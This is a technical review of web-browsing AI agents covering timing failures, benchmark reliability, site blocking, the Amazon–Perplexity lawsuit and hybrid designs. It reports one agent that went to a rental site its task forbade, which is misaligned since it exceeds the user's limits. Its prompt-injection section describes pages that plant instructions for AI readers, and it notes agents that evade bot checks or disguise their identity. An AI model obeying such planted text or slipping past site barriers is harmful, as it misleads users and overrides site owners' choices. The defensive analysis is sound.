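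Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent reads it and $s_u$ its state when the action arrives. $\mathrm{Bind}(a,s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

The first condition is that the page has changed, and the second is that the change affects what the action refers to. A ticking clock in the corner meets only the first. If the user wants the kettle for under £30 and its price rises from £28 to £35 while the model is reasoning, both conditions hold, even though the buy button hasn't moved.

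On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advert loads over the page shortly after the articles appear, so a click meant for an article can open the advert. A retrieval-and-summary pipeline can also work from an old copy of a page, but it can't click the wrong thing because it doesn't click at all.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages they built to change on a fixed schedule.

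| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes were Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, which click elements instead of screen positions. Their clicks still reach an element that has moved, and if the element is gone, the click usually fails instead of hitting something else. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed the layout tests too, so reading the structure is not enough by itself.

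If the price changes just before the agent clicks, selecting the button by element doesn't stop the agent from accepting the new price. Time limits can also leave an agent stuck in a loop, where it repeatedly requests a new code and reasons for so long that the code expires. Timing was already a known weakness in early 2025, when *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 50 small browser challenges. GPT-4o completed 41.2% and people completed 95.7%, and the gap was especially large on tasks that needed precise timing.

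Jiang and colleagues designed their pages to change during the gap, so their results show how agents respond to such changes but not how often they happen in ordinary use. They also treat the gap as a security problem, since a hostile site could time its changes to redirect an agent's clicks.

### Checking again just before the click

The remedy in *Atomicity for Agents* is to check, just before the agent acts, whether the page has changed since the agent read it. The software uses two functions built into browsers, which start recording when the agent reads the page. One records elements that scripts add, remove or rewrite, and the other records elements that change size. If neither has recorded a change, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user. The check is meant to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

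Jiang and colleagues added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed every kind of test. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. All 14 failed without the check and none failed with it. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the unprotected gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. Telling the model in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because it was still choosing from an old observation.

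The test measured whether the check prevented the wrong action, not whether the agent then finished its task. For example, if the user's password has expired, cancelling a click doesn't log them in. The check can also stop the agent for a harmless change, such as an advert refreshing. If a page makes one such change a minute on average, an agent that takes 23 steps with ten seconds of reasoning each would face nearly four changes per task, and an alert for each would soon annoy the user. The agent could instead read the page again and choose a new action, but this requires another model call.

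Jiang and colleagues discuss two other approaches. A model could judge after each action whether the result matches the intention, but by then the agent may already have placed an order. Browsers could also let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the price still being £28, and refuse the click if the condition was no longer true. That would close the remaining gap, but browsers don't offer this yet.

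Faster agents also give a page less time to change. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model finishes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gain comes from changes to Codex, the program that runs the model. A page can still change within one or two seconds, though, for example when an advert loads.

### Ordinary changes and clicks that miss

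Many pages look ready before they are complete. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots of live websites. After opening a page, the agent waits between one and eight seconds, continuing as soon as the page has settled. The software Han started from always waited three seconds, which wastes time on fast pages and is too short for slow ones.

Element numbers can also go out of date. If the software renumbers a page's controls after an update, number 12 may be a different button or may not exist. An agent with a long history might reuse an old number. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) therefore omits old coordinates and element references when it summarises its earlier steps, but keeps facts such as a figure it read in a spreadsheet.

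A pop-up causes more trouble if it opens after the agent has chosen where to click than if it is already open when the agent reads the page. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) found in *WAREX* that agents typically deal correctly with a harmless pop-up that has a close button.

Some lists load more entries as the user scrolls, and an agent can mistake a pause in loading for the end of the list. Scroll limits can also keep an agent from reaching the end. The software Han started with ended any task after ten scrolls in a row, which cut off an agent that was reading a long table. Han changed the rule to apply only if the page has also stopped changing.

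An agent can lose track of a page even when the page hasn't changed, because the software between the model and the browser has failed to carry out an action. Han found several such faults:

| What the model tried to do | What happened | What Han changed |
|---|---|---|
| Click a point on the screen | The click landed at three-quarters of the intended coordinates | Shrink the screenshot to a known size and scale the coordinates back up |
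| Choose from a dropdown | The browser drew the options outside the page, so the screenshot didn't show them | Set the option directly |
| Type a query and submit it | The software never pressed Enter, in 79 of 356 typing actions | Press Enter |
| Click inside an embedded chart | The chart ignored the click | Send the click to the element inside the chart's frame |
| Carry on after a successful click in a frame | The software reported that nothing had changed, and the model gave up | Check the frame for changes as well as the main page |

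The first fault arose because the model's interface shrank each screenshot before the model saw it. The model gave correct coordinates for the smaller image, but the software applied them to the full-size page. A version with the fix completed 20 of 24 tasks, up from eight. That version also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix.

WebFovea came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a competition with 100 hidden tasks on live websites. Its score rose from 31 to 57 over four submissions in five days, all using Claude Opus 4.6. Better software seems to have nearly doubled the score, although each submission ran only once and live sites vary. Han estimates that about seven of the first ten extra points came from finishing more tasks before time ran out.

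Accurate reports about failed actions did not always stop the agent from repeating them. In ten tasks where the agent kept repeating an action, Han added a note that nothing had changed. The model acknowledged the notes but kept repeating the action, and it still completed none of the ten tasks. In the final version, the software enforces hard limits on some actions.

### When pages fail to load

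Kara and colleagues tested a different kind of trouble by putting a proxy, a program that relays and can alter web traffic, between agents and three existing benchmarks. They used 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL, which has copies of popular websites, and all 643 from WebVoyager, which uses 15 live sites. Each benchmark had its own agent, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o. The proxy created three kinds of fault:

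- For a network error, it added a ten-second delay and displayed an error page instead of the content.
- For a server error, it returned code 500, which means that the site has failed internally.
- For a script failure, it delayed scripts by ten seconds, so that buttons or images could be missing or broken.

In some runs, the prompt also told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

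| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41 |

Most people would reload the page after a network error, but on WebArena the agent tended to give up, and its average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2. On WebVoyager, it kept going for 24.4 steps instead of 17.1 but still almost always failed. Server errors did less damage there because that agent's software sends it to Google, where it can continue from the search page.

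Telling the agent to refresh recovered almost all of the score lost on WebVoyager and part of the score lost on WebArena. It didn't help with network errors on REAL, where the agent took three times as many steps and completed one task fewer. A prompt could help with error pages, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' test, because the model can see an error page when it chooses its next action. If the page changes while the model is reasoning, the model can't see the change until after it clicks.

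Late scripts had little effect on WebVoyager, probably because live pages load many scripts and the proxy delayed only five requests per task. WebArena and REAL load fewer scripts, so each delay mattered more. The browser library also made a difference. Delays of more than five seconds clearly hurt the two agents that used Playwright, while WebVoyager, which uses Selenium, did worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds.

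GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may recover from these faults more often. Still, the WebVoyager result suggests that developers should first check whether an agent tries reloading the page, and only then look for a more complicated fix.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. Steiner and colleagues' browsing agent averaged 23 steps per task. At 98% per step, the chance that all 23 succeed is

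$$0.98^{23} \approx 0.63.$$

An agent that took 23 steps to finish a task would get through all of them 79% of the time if each step had a 99% chance of success, and 31% of the time if each had a 95% chance. A pipeline that needed seven model calls, each with a 98% chance of success, would finish 87% of the time. Shorter tasks have fewer steps that can fail, whichever design the agent uses.

Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of completing the task becomes

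$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

Repairing half the errors would raise the success rate from 63% to 79%, and repairing four-fifths would raise it to 91%. But repairs take extra steps, such as reloading a blank page, and some errors are permanent. For example, an agent may not be able to cancel an order it placed by mistake.

Errors also cluster, because one fault can affect many steps. The wrong coordinates in WebFovea spoiled click after click. In another 15 of Han's 305 runs, the model added stray formatting text to its replies, and the software typed this text into search boxes. The text stayed in the agent's history, so the model repeated it at later steps. Of the 13 runs Han could score, 12 failed.

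When errors cluster in certain tasks, the success rate per step is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent fails at every step in 2% of tasks and never fails in the others. If all the tasks are the same length, its success rate per step is still 98%, but it completes 98% of tasks instead of the 63% it would complete if errors were independent. Retrying doesn't help, because the same 2% of tasks fail every time. With independent errors, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 95%.

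In one expense claim task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the variation to path dependence, meaning early choices in a long task affect everything that comes after.

### Frozen sites hide change, and live sites outdate the answers

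*WebForge* (2026) argues that controlled test sites overstate how robust agents are because the sites lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. The large drops in the WAREX experiment support that view.

Even a self-hosted site can change between tasks if an agent deletes a file or posts a comment, and in WebArena such changes could affect later tasks. *WebArena-Pro*, a successor from November 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications and resets the applications before every task. WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, deals mainly with scoring errors. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its tasks and reference answers were audited, and it scores results by fixed rules.

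A task's reference answer can become wrong when the live website changes. In Han's analysis of 100 public tasks from *WebRetriever*, 13 reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. An agent that read the current page correctly could fail those tasks. Another 16 tasks used sites that Han's network couldn't reach.

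Huang and colleagues measured how quickly answers go out of date. They saved an agent's results for their 77 everyday tasks and later had a model judge them again against the live pages the agent had cited. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. When three agents did the tasks afresh 30 days apart, their scores showed no systematic decline, so the drop came from changes to the web, not from the tasks becoming harder.

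Researchers often remove or update old tasks, but in different ways. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved travel dates into the future and kept 588 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536, removing outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from its network. One of its agents scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the smaller one. Two WebVoyager scores from the same year can therefore differ by almost nine points because of the choice of tasks alone.

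### Scores in late 2026

Recent scores range from nearly perfect to below 50%, depending on the benchmark. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists the scores that developers have reported. WebRetriever's hardest test requires an agent to find a page on a live site, operate it and return an exact answer.

| Benchmark | Leading result | Score |
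|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Browser Use Cloud, scored by its developer's own judge | 97.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4, reported by OpenAI | 93.0% |
| *WebArena-Pro* | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |
| *WebRetriever*, hardest test | Claude Computer Use with Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |

The Online-Mind2Web scores date from April 2026 or earlier, and 97.0% was still the highest in July. They suggest that agents can now do most of the benchmark's tasks, but scores vary widely depending on the judge. An agent called Navigator scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge. Claude 4.5 scored lower with human judges (55.0%) than with WebJudge (59.3%). Navigator therefore led by 24 points with human judges and by five with WebJudge. A system using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5%, and its developer published the results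 of all 300 tasks, which makes that score easier to check than the two higher ones.

Scores on the harder tests have also risen quickly. The agents first tested in *WebRetriever* succeeded, according to human judges, in an average of 21.1% of attempts at basic navigation and 11.8% when they also had to extract the answer. On the hardest test, Claude Computer Use rose from 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47% with Claude Opus 4.8. WebFovea scored its 57 points on different tasks, so that score doesn't show that it would beat Claude Computer Use's 47%.

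In *WebArena-Pro*, the program running the model may also matter. OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%, close to the leaders, while GenericAgent reached at most 30.3%. But GenericAgent's best results came with different models, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the program alone.

### Success once and success every time

Many published scores, including those on Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, come from one run per agent. An agent's results on individual tasks can vary a lot between runs, which a single success rate doesn't show. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual page controls, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time.

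Some of this variation comes from the model. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that outputs can differ between runs even at a fixed setting, because of how the hardware divides the calculations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) also points to ambiguous instructions and to agents approaching the same task in different ways.

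One stricter measure, called pass^k, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its pass^8, the estimated chance that it succeeds eight times in a row, is 1/45, or 2.2%. Ten trials are too few for a firm estimate, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. Both figures are far below the 80% that a leaderboard would show.

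Tests with repeated runs find large gaps of this kind. *AMBER* (2026) ran a nine-billion-parameter model five times on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. With the paper's memory method, the model solved 53.5% of tasks at least once but only 36.2% in three or more runs. When it kept its past reasoning instead, those figures were 43.3% and 25.2%. The memory method therefore helped the model solve tasks more consistently, as well as solve more of them at least once.

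*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varied the details of each task. On ServiceNow, the business software used in WorkArena, the chance that a browsing agent completed all ten versions of a task averaged 15.2% with GPT-5.4 and 12.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A command-line agent reached 45.5% and 33.3% with the same models, but with two Claude models it was less consistent than the browsing agent. A company that wants an agent to handle every expense claim or support ticket needs this figure more than the average success rate.

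## Do websites admit these agents, and can the agents trust the pages?

Most popular websites serve both kinds of agent, but about one in five refuses a program that claims to be a well-known AI fetcher. A browsing agent on the user's own computer is harder to recognise, so sites use CAPTCHAs and look for unusual typing or mouse movements, and Amazon has also gone to court. A page's text may be written to steer the model, and a misled agent can do more harm if it is logged in to the user's accounts.

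### Refusing a fetcher by name

A web request normally includes a *user-agent string*, a short text identifying the program that sent it. ChatGPT fetches pages for live questions under the name ChatGPT-User, while GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon, which had already blocked GPTBot, had added a rule against ChatGPT-User.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how common such refusals are by requesting pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, changing only the name used in the requests. They counted a refusal only if the site served ordinary Chrome requests made within the same minute or two.

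| Name given | What uses the name | Sites that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | An ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| Unknown research bot | Nothing well known | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's live fetcher | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity's live fetcher | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's live fetcher | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% |
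| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

None of these requests came from the companies' own network addresses, so a site that checks addresses would have detected the imitation. Sites have long used this check to catch crawlers that falsely claim to be Googlebot. Chen and colleagues also used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that their imitation had been refused, and it received 77% of them. The fetcher itself skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. The table therefore overstates how often sites refuse Anthropic's fetcher. Chen and colleagues did not run this test with OpenAI's or Perplexity's fetchers.

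Many refusals come from companies that deliver pages and filter traffic for other sites. Two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the refusals aimed at live fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid those fetchers, so that file is a poor predictor of access. About 4% of the refusals of AI names were requests for payment. On less popular sites, the refusal rate for live fetchers fell to 8–11%.

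Sites may refuse a fetcher because it identifies itself honestly. In a smaller test, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. This gives developers a reason to disguise their fetchers, as xAI did in the *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tests. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that sites can verify who sent them. But signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists Comet and Browser Use among the agents that don't do it.

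### Recognising a browsing agent

A browsing agent that runs on the user's computer typically has an ordinary browser's user-agent string and a home internet address. Using a full browser also helps it get in. Chen and colleagues found that, among sites that served a full Chrome browser, 10.4% refused a simpler program that called itself Chrome, and 12.9% refused Chrome running without a visible window. An agent loses its advantage if it identifies itself, since 19.3% of those sites refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User.

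Websites block other automated browsers about as often. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) measured blocking on 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups and found rates from 7% to 15%. Bot detection caused 82% of the blocks.

Wang and colleagues built a website where seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They then switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The other six, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, finished the tasks. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid service, which may detect more.

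The agents' behaviour was easier to recognise. All seven made the mouse pointer jump straight to each target, and several pasted text into fields instead of typing it. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from one another and from 56 students almost perfectly. Its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it had not been trained on. Adding technical details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, raised the score to at least 0.93. But developers could make their agents move the pointer and type more like people, so these signals may not last.

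A site that suspects a bot can show a CAPTCHA. *Broken Gates* (2026) had several agents try to log in to test sites, with 20 attempts at each defence. Manus failed every time, and Comet declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Browser Use and Skyvern, however, have their own CAPTCHA solvers. Results also depend on the model and the software around it. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 identified where to click on one CAPTCHA but failed to click there.

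Sites can become harder for an agent to access as it sends more requests. For *Back to Basics*, the researchers waited two minutes between tasks on the same site because bot checks increased with the number of requests from one address. They still had to drop nine sites, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary show CAPTCHAs only sometimes, which makes benchmark scores harder to compare. A person who sends an agent to buy one kettle may have less trouble than a company that runs thousands of tasks from one address.

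### When a block becomes a wrong answer

An agent can mistake a bot check for the page it requested. In *CocoaBench* (2026), Codex was looking up citation counts for certain papers when Cloudflare returned a security check instead of the database record. The agent found no citations on that page and answered "zero".

An agent can recognise that a site is blocking it and still fail its task. In a run from *ClawBench* (2026), a browsing agent had to apply for a rental on Zillow, a property site. It correctly identified the bot check, tried and failed to get past it, then switched to another rental site, which the task didn't allow. It stopped there without applying for anything.

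Chen and colleagues gave six open models the text of 38 website refusals in place of the pages that a browser received. A judge model compared the resulting answers with answers based on the browser's copy. Important differences were 83 to 100 percentage points more common than between answers based on two ordinary copies of the same page. A fetch tool could prevent some of these errors by reporting the refusal to the model as a failed request.

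### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

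Amazon then tried a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. In its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon argues that an agent must identify itself and have the store's permission as well as the customer's. It also told the court that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and raised security concerns. Perplexity replied that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and show shoppers more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals,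 9th Circ. Told*).

The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon in the appeal. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, supported Perplexity.

On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

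Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for operating the page. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

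The decision protects some agents more than others. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run their browsers in the cloud, so unlike Comet's, their requests don't pass through the user's computer. Cooley warns that cloud-based designs carry more legal risk. The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that an agent breaks its terms of service.

Amazon has since turned to that argument. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before.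 Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's choice whether to take part.

Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. If Amazon wins on its terms of service, a customer's permission may not be enough for an agent to shop there. Meanwhile, Amazon can keep blocking any agent it can recognise.

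### When a page tries to instruct the model

In *prompt injection*, a model follows an instruction that came from a web page or another outside source rather than from the user. This can happen because the user's request and the page's text reach the model as tokens in the same context, so the model has to judge which text to obey and which to treat only as information. For example, the kettle page might include an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the Arden kettle above all others. The model should treat that instruction as advertising, but may follow it.

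Both designs read text written by strangers, but the instruction can reach the main model in different ways. A summariser asked for the kettle's price may drop the line as irrelevant, or it may follow the line and return a glowing summary, with nothing to show the main model where the praise came from. In a pipeline without a summariser, such as Search-R1, the main model would receive the line directly. A browsing agent such as BrowserAgent could copy the line into its notes, where it would remain after the agent left the page.

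What an agent reads also depends on how it observes the page. A parser may extract text that the page's styling hides from people, but an agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't see it.

The harm a misled agent can do depends on its tools and accounts. A pipeline that only searches and reads will mostly give a bad answer, though it could leak private details by including them in a query. A browsing agent that is logged in to a shop or an email account could place an order or send a message. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious sites could use prompt injection to extract a user's sensitive information.

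Chen and colleagues cite two earlier scans that found tens of thousands of web pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models tested mostly ignored them. Chen and colleagues' own study found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the version sent to browsers. One, a major news publisher, gave every AI fetcher a page containing a bank's sponsored text. People who opened the same address in a browser got the article without that text, so checking an AI's answer this way would not have revealed the advert.

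Some sites openly publish instructions for language models in a file called llms.txt. Of 6,648 domains, 17% had such a file. About 70 sites used it to tell models how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. Every open model tested acted as these instructions directed more often when they were left in than when they were removed. Warning the model that retrieved text was untrusted didn't remove the effect.

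These tests show that a warning in the prompt is not a reliable defence. They don't show how often a hostile page could take over a current commercial browsing agent, because following a company's preferred description of itself is much less serious than sending someone a password.

Chen and colleagues suggest that answer services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the AI copy. That would catch the bank's advert but miss most instructions to models, because 76 of the 77 sites whose AI copies contained wording typical of such instructions gave browsers the same text. Filtering the page can work better against attacks, but it can also make the agent useless. FocusAgent, for example, filtered out malicious pop-ups and then couldn't close them.

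Developers can also limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that only compares kettles can use a browser that isn't logged in to anything, and one that buys them can ask the user to approve each payment. The approval screen should take the product and price directly from the checkout page, because a misled model might describe the order wrongly.

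## Can one agent combine both designs?

A *hybrid agent* has both search-and-fetch tools and browser actions. In tests published in October 2026, a simple hybrid gathered facts as well as search agents did and operated websites better than the average browsing agent, but it read several times as much text at each model call. Developers can reduce the amount of text by giving the model each page in a single form, by opening a browser only when a plain download fails, or by using functions that the website provides.

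### Each design on the other's tasks

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four search agents and three browsing agents on each other's tasks, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. It used 100 tasks from WideSearch, which requires gathering facts from many pages, and 100 from WebArena-Verified, which requires operating self-hosted sites. The search agents consistently scored below the browsing agents' average on WebArena-Verified, and the browsing agents consistently scored below the search agents' average on WideSearch.

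The search agents did badly on WebArena-Verified even though the researchers gave them commands for clicking and typing. They still received pages as cleaned text, which often leaves out buttons and input fields, so they often couldn't see what they could click or type into. The browsing agents saw these controls, but their long accessibility trees used up the context when a task needed facts from many sites.

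Kim and colleagues then built a hybrid that could search the web, read cleaned text, and operate pages through the accessibility tree:

| | WideSearch | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the agents designed for the benchmark | 65.8 | 54.7% |
| Hybrid's score | 66.0 | 74.0% |
| Input tokens per call, designed agents | 46,700 | 10,200 |
| Input tokens per call, hybrid | 182,200 (up 290%) | 74,200 (up 626%) |
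| Cost of 100 calls, designed agents | $0.33 | $0.19 |
| Cost of 100 calls, hybrid | $1.21 | $0.39 |

The 19-point lead on WebArena-Verified is measured against the average of three browsing agents, so the lead over the best of them may be smaller. The token counts are per call and don't show how much more a whole task costs. On WebArena-Verified, the cost per call only doubled while tokens per call rose sevenfold, probably because much of the extra text was repeated and qualified for the caching discount.

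The hybrid used so many tokens because it often read the same page as both cleaned text and an accessibility tree. If a fact was missing or unclear in one, the hybrid looked in the other. It also compared the two to check that nothing was missing from either.

A second hybrid saved pages to files, as Liu and colleagues' Fetch-then-Explore does, and could search the saved copies of both forms. It did better on WideSearch at a lower cost but worse on WebArena-Verified. A keyword search could find the right text without showing the agent how to use the controls around it, and the agent ran out of turns looking for those controls.

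### One form for reading and acting

Web$hell, the system that Kim and colleagues propose, gives the model a single version of each page that it can both read and operate. It works like this:

1. The agent sends a search query. The software runs the search, loads the top-ranked pages, and reports any that return an error or a CAPTCHA.
2. A program called a compiler converts each page's DOM into *objects* by fixed rules, without calling a model. An information object might be a paragraph or a table cell, and an action object might be a button or a whole form. Each has an address, a value, and references to related objects.
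3. The software stores the objects in a cache, with a table of contents for each page.
4. The agent searches the cached pages for a word or reads the parts it wants.
5. To act, the agent sends the address of an action object. The software carries out the action on the live page, compiles the result, and reports what changed. The earlier version stays in the cache for reading only.

On the kettle page, the section headed "Arden kettle" would contain the price and a reference to the "Add to basket" button. An agent that found the price by searching could then press the button without reading the page again in another form.

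The references also preserve context that other formats lose. One task was to find an old article in a news archive. The hybrid received the archive's search form as an unlabelled box and a button, so it kept pressing "load more" until it ran out of turns. The compiler kept the form's label, and the agent using the compiled page searched for the article and found it.

The compiler also keeps structured data embedded in a page, including data that the page doesn't display. The commercial fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested discarded such data. But the objects are text, so an agent still can't read a chart drawn on a canvas. They also don't seem to record which element covers another, so the cookie notice over the kettle's button could still block a click.

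### Scores, costs and an absent rival

The main comparison used six benchmarks. Three are new to this report. SealQA has questions with conflicting search results, DeepResearchBench tests writing research reports, and DeepWeb-Bench tests working out figures from many sources. The competing systems were the second hybrid, Fetch-then-Explore, and CLI-Anything Browser, an open-source tool that lets an agent search a page's accessibility tree with text commands. Scores are out of 100.

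| | Web$hell | Hybrid with saved files | Fetch-then-Explore | CLI-Anything Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 78.2 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
| SealQA | 72.0 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| WebArena-Verified | 67.9 | 57.8 | 26.4 | 57.5 |
| WebWalkerQA | 67.1 | 59.0 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepResearchBench | 53.4 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| DeepWeb-Bench | 31.1 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Cost per task, first two | $0.062 | $0.070 | $0.063 | $0.102 |
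| Cost per task, middle two | $0.022 | $0.024 | $0.027 | $0.044 |
| Cost per task, last two | $0.096 | $0.111 | $0.097 | $0.137 |

The new system scored highest on every benchmark and cost slightly less than the cheapest rival in each pair. Its lead was clearest on WebArena-Verified, where it completed about 80 more of the 789 tasks than the hybrid. It led by 14 questions out of 254 on SealQA, and its lead on DeepResearchBench was too small to matter. It averaged 15 turns per task on the two navigation benchmarks, compared with 24 for the hybrid.

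Kim and colleagues built both Web$hell, the winning system, and the hybrids it was meant to improve on, but they left the hybrid that was better at navigation out of this comparison. That hybrid had no saved files and completed 74.0% of 100 sampled WebArena-Verified tasks. The hybrid in the table had saved files, although the researchers had already found that adding them lowered navigation scores. Web$hell's 67.9% comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't tell whether it completes more tasks than the simpler hybrid or only costs less.

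A separate test supports the central idea more directly. The researchers removed the references that connect information to actions, so the agent had to request a separate list of controls before it could click anything. Performance fell and costs rose on both navigation benchmarks.

With the cache, adding up to 400 irrelevant pages hardly changed the system's accuracy or cost on SealQA, while the cost of Fetch-then-Explore more than doubled because it often listed every saved file before choosing one. But the agent can still miss the right part of the cache. When the software loaded ten pages per search on WideSearch, 9.5% of the correct information in the cache never reached the model.

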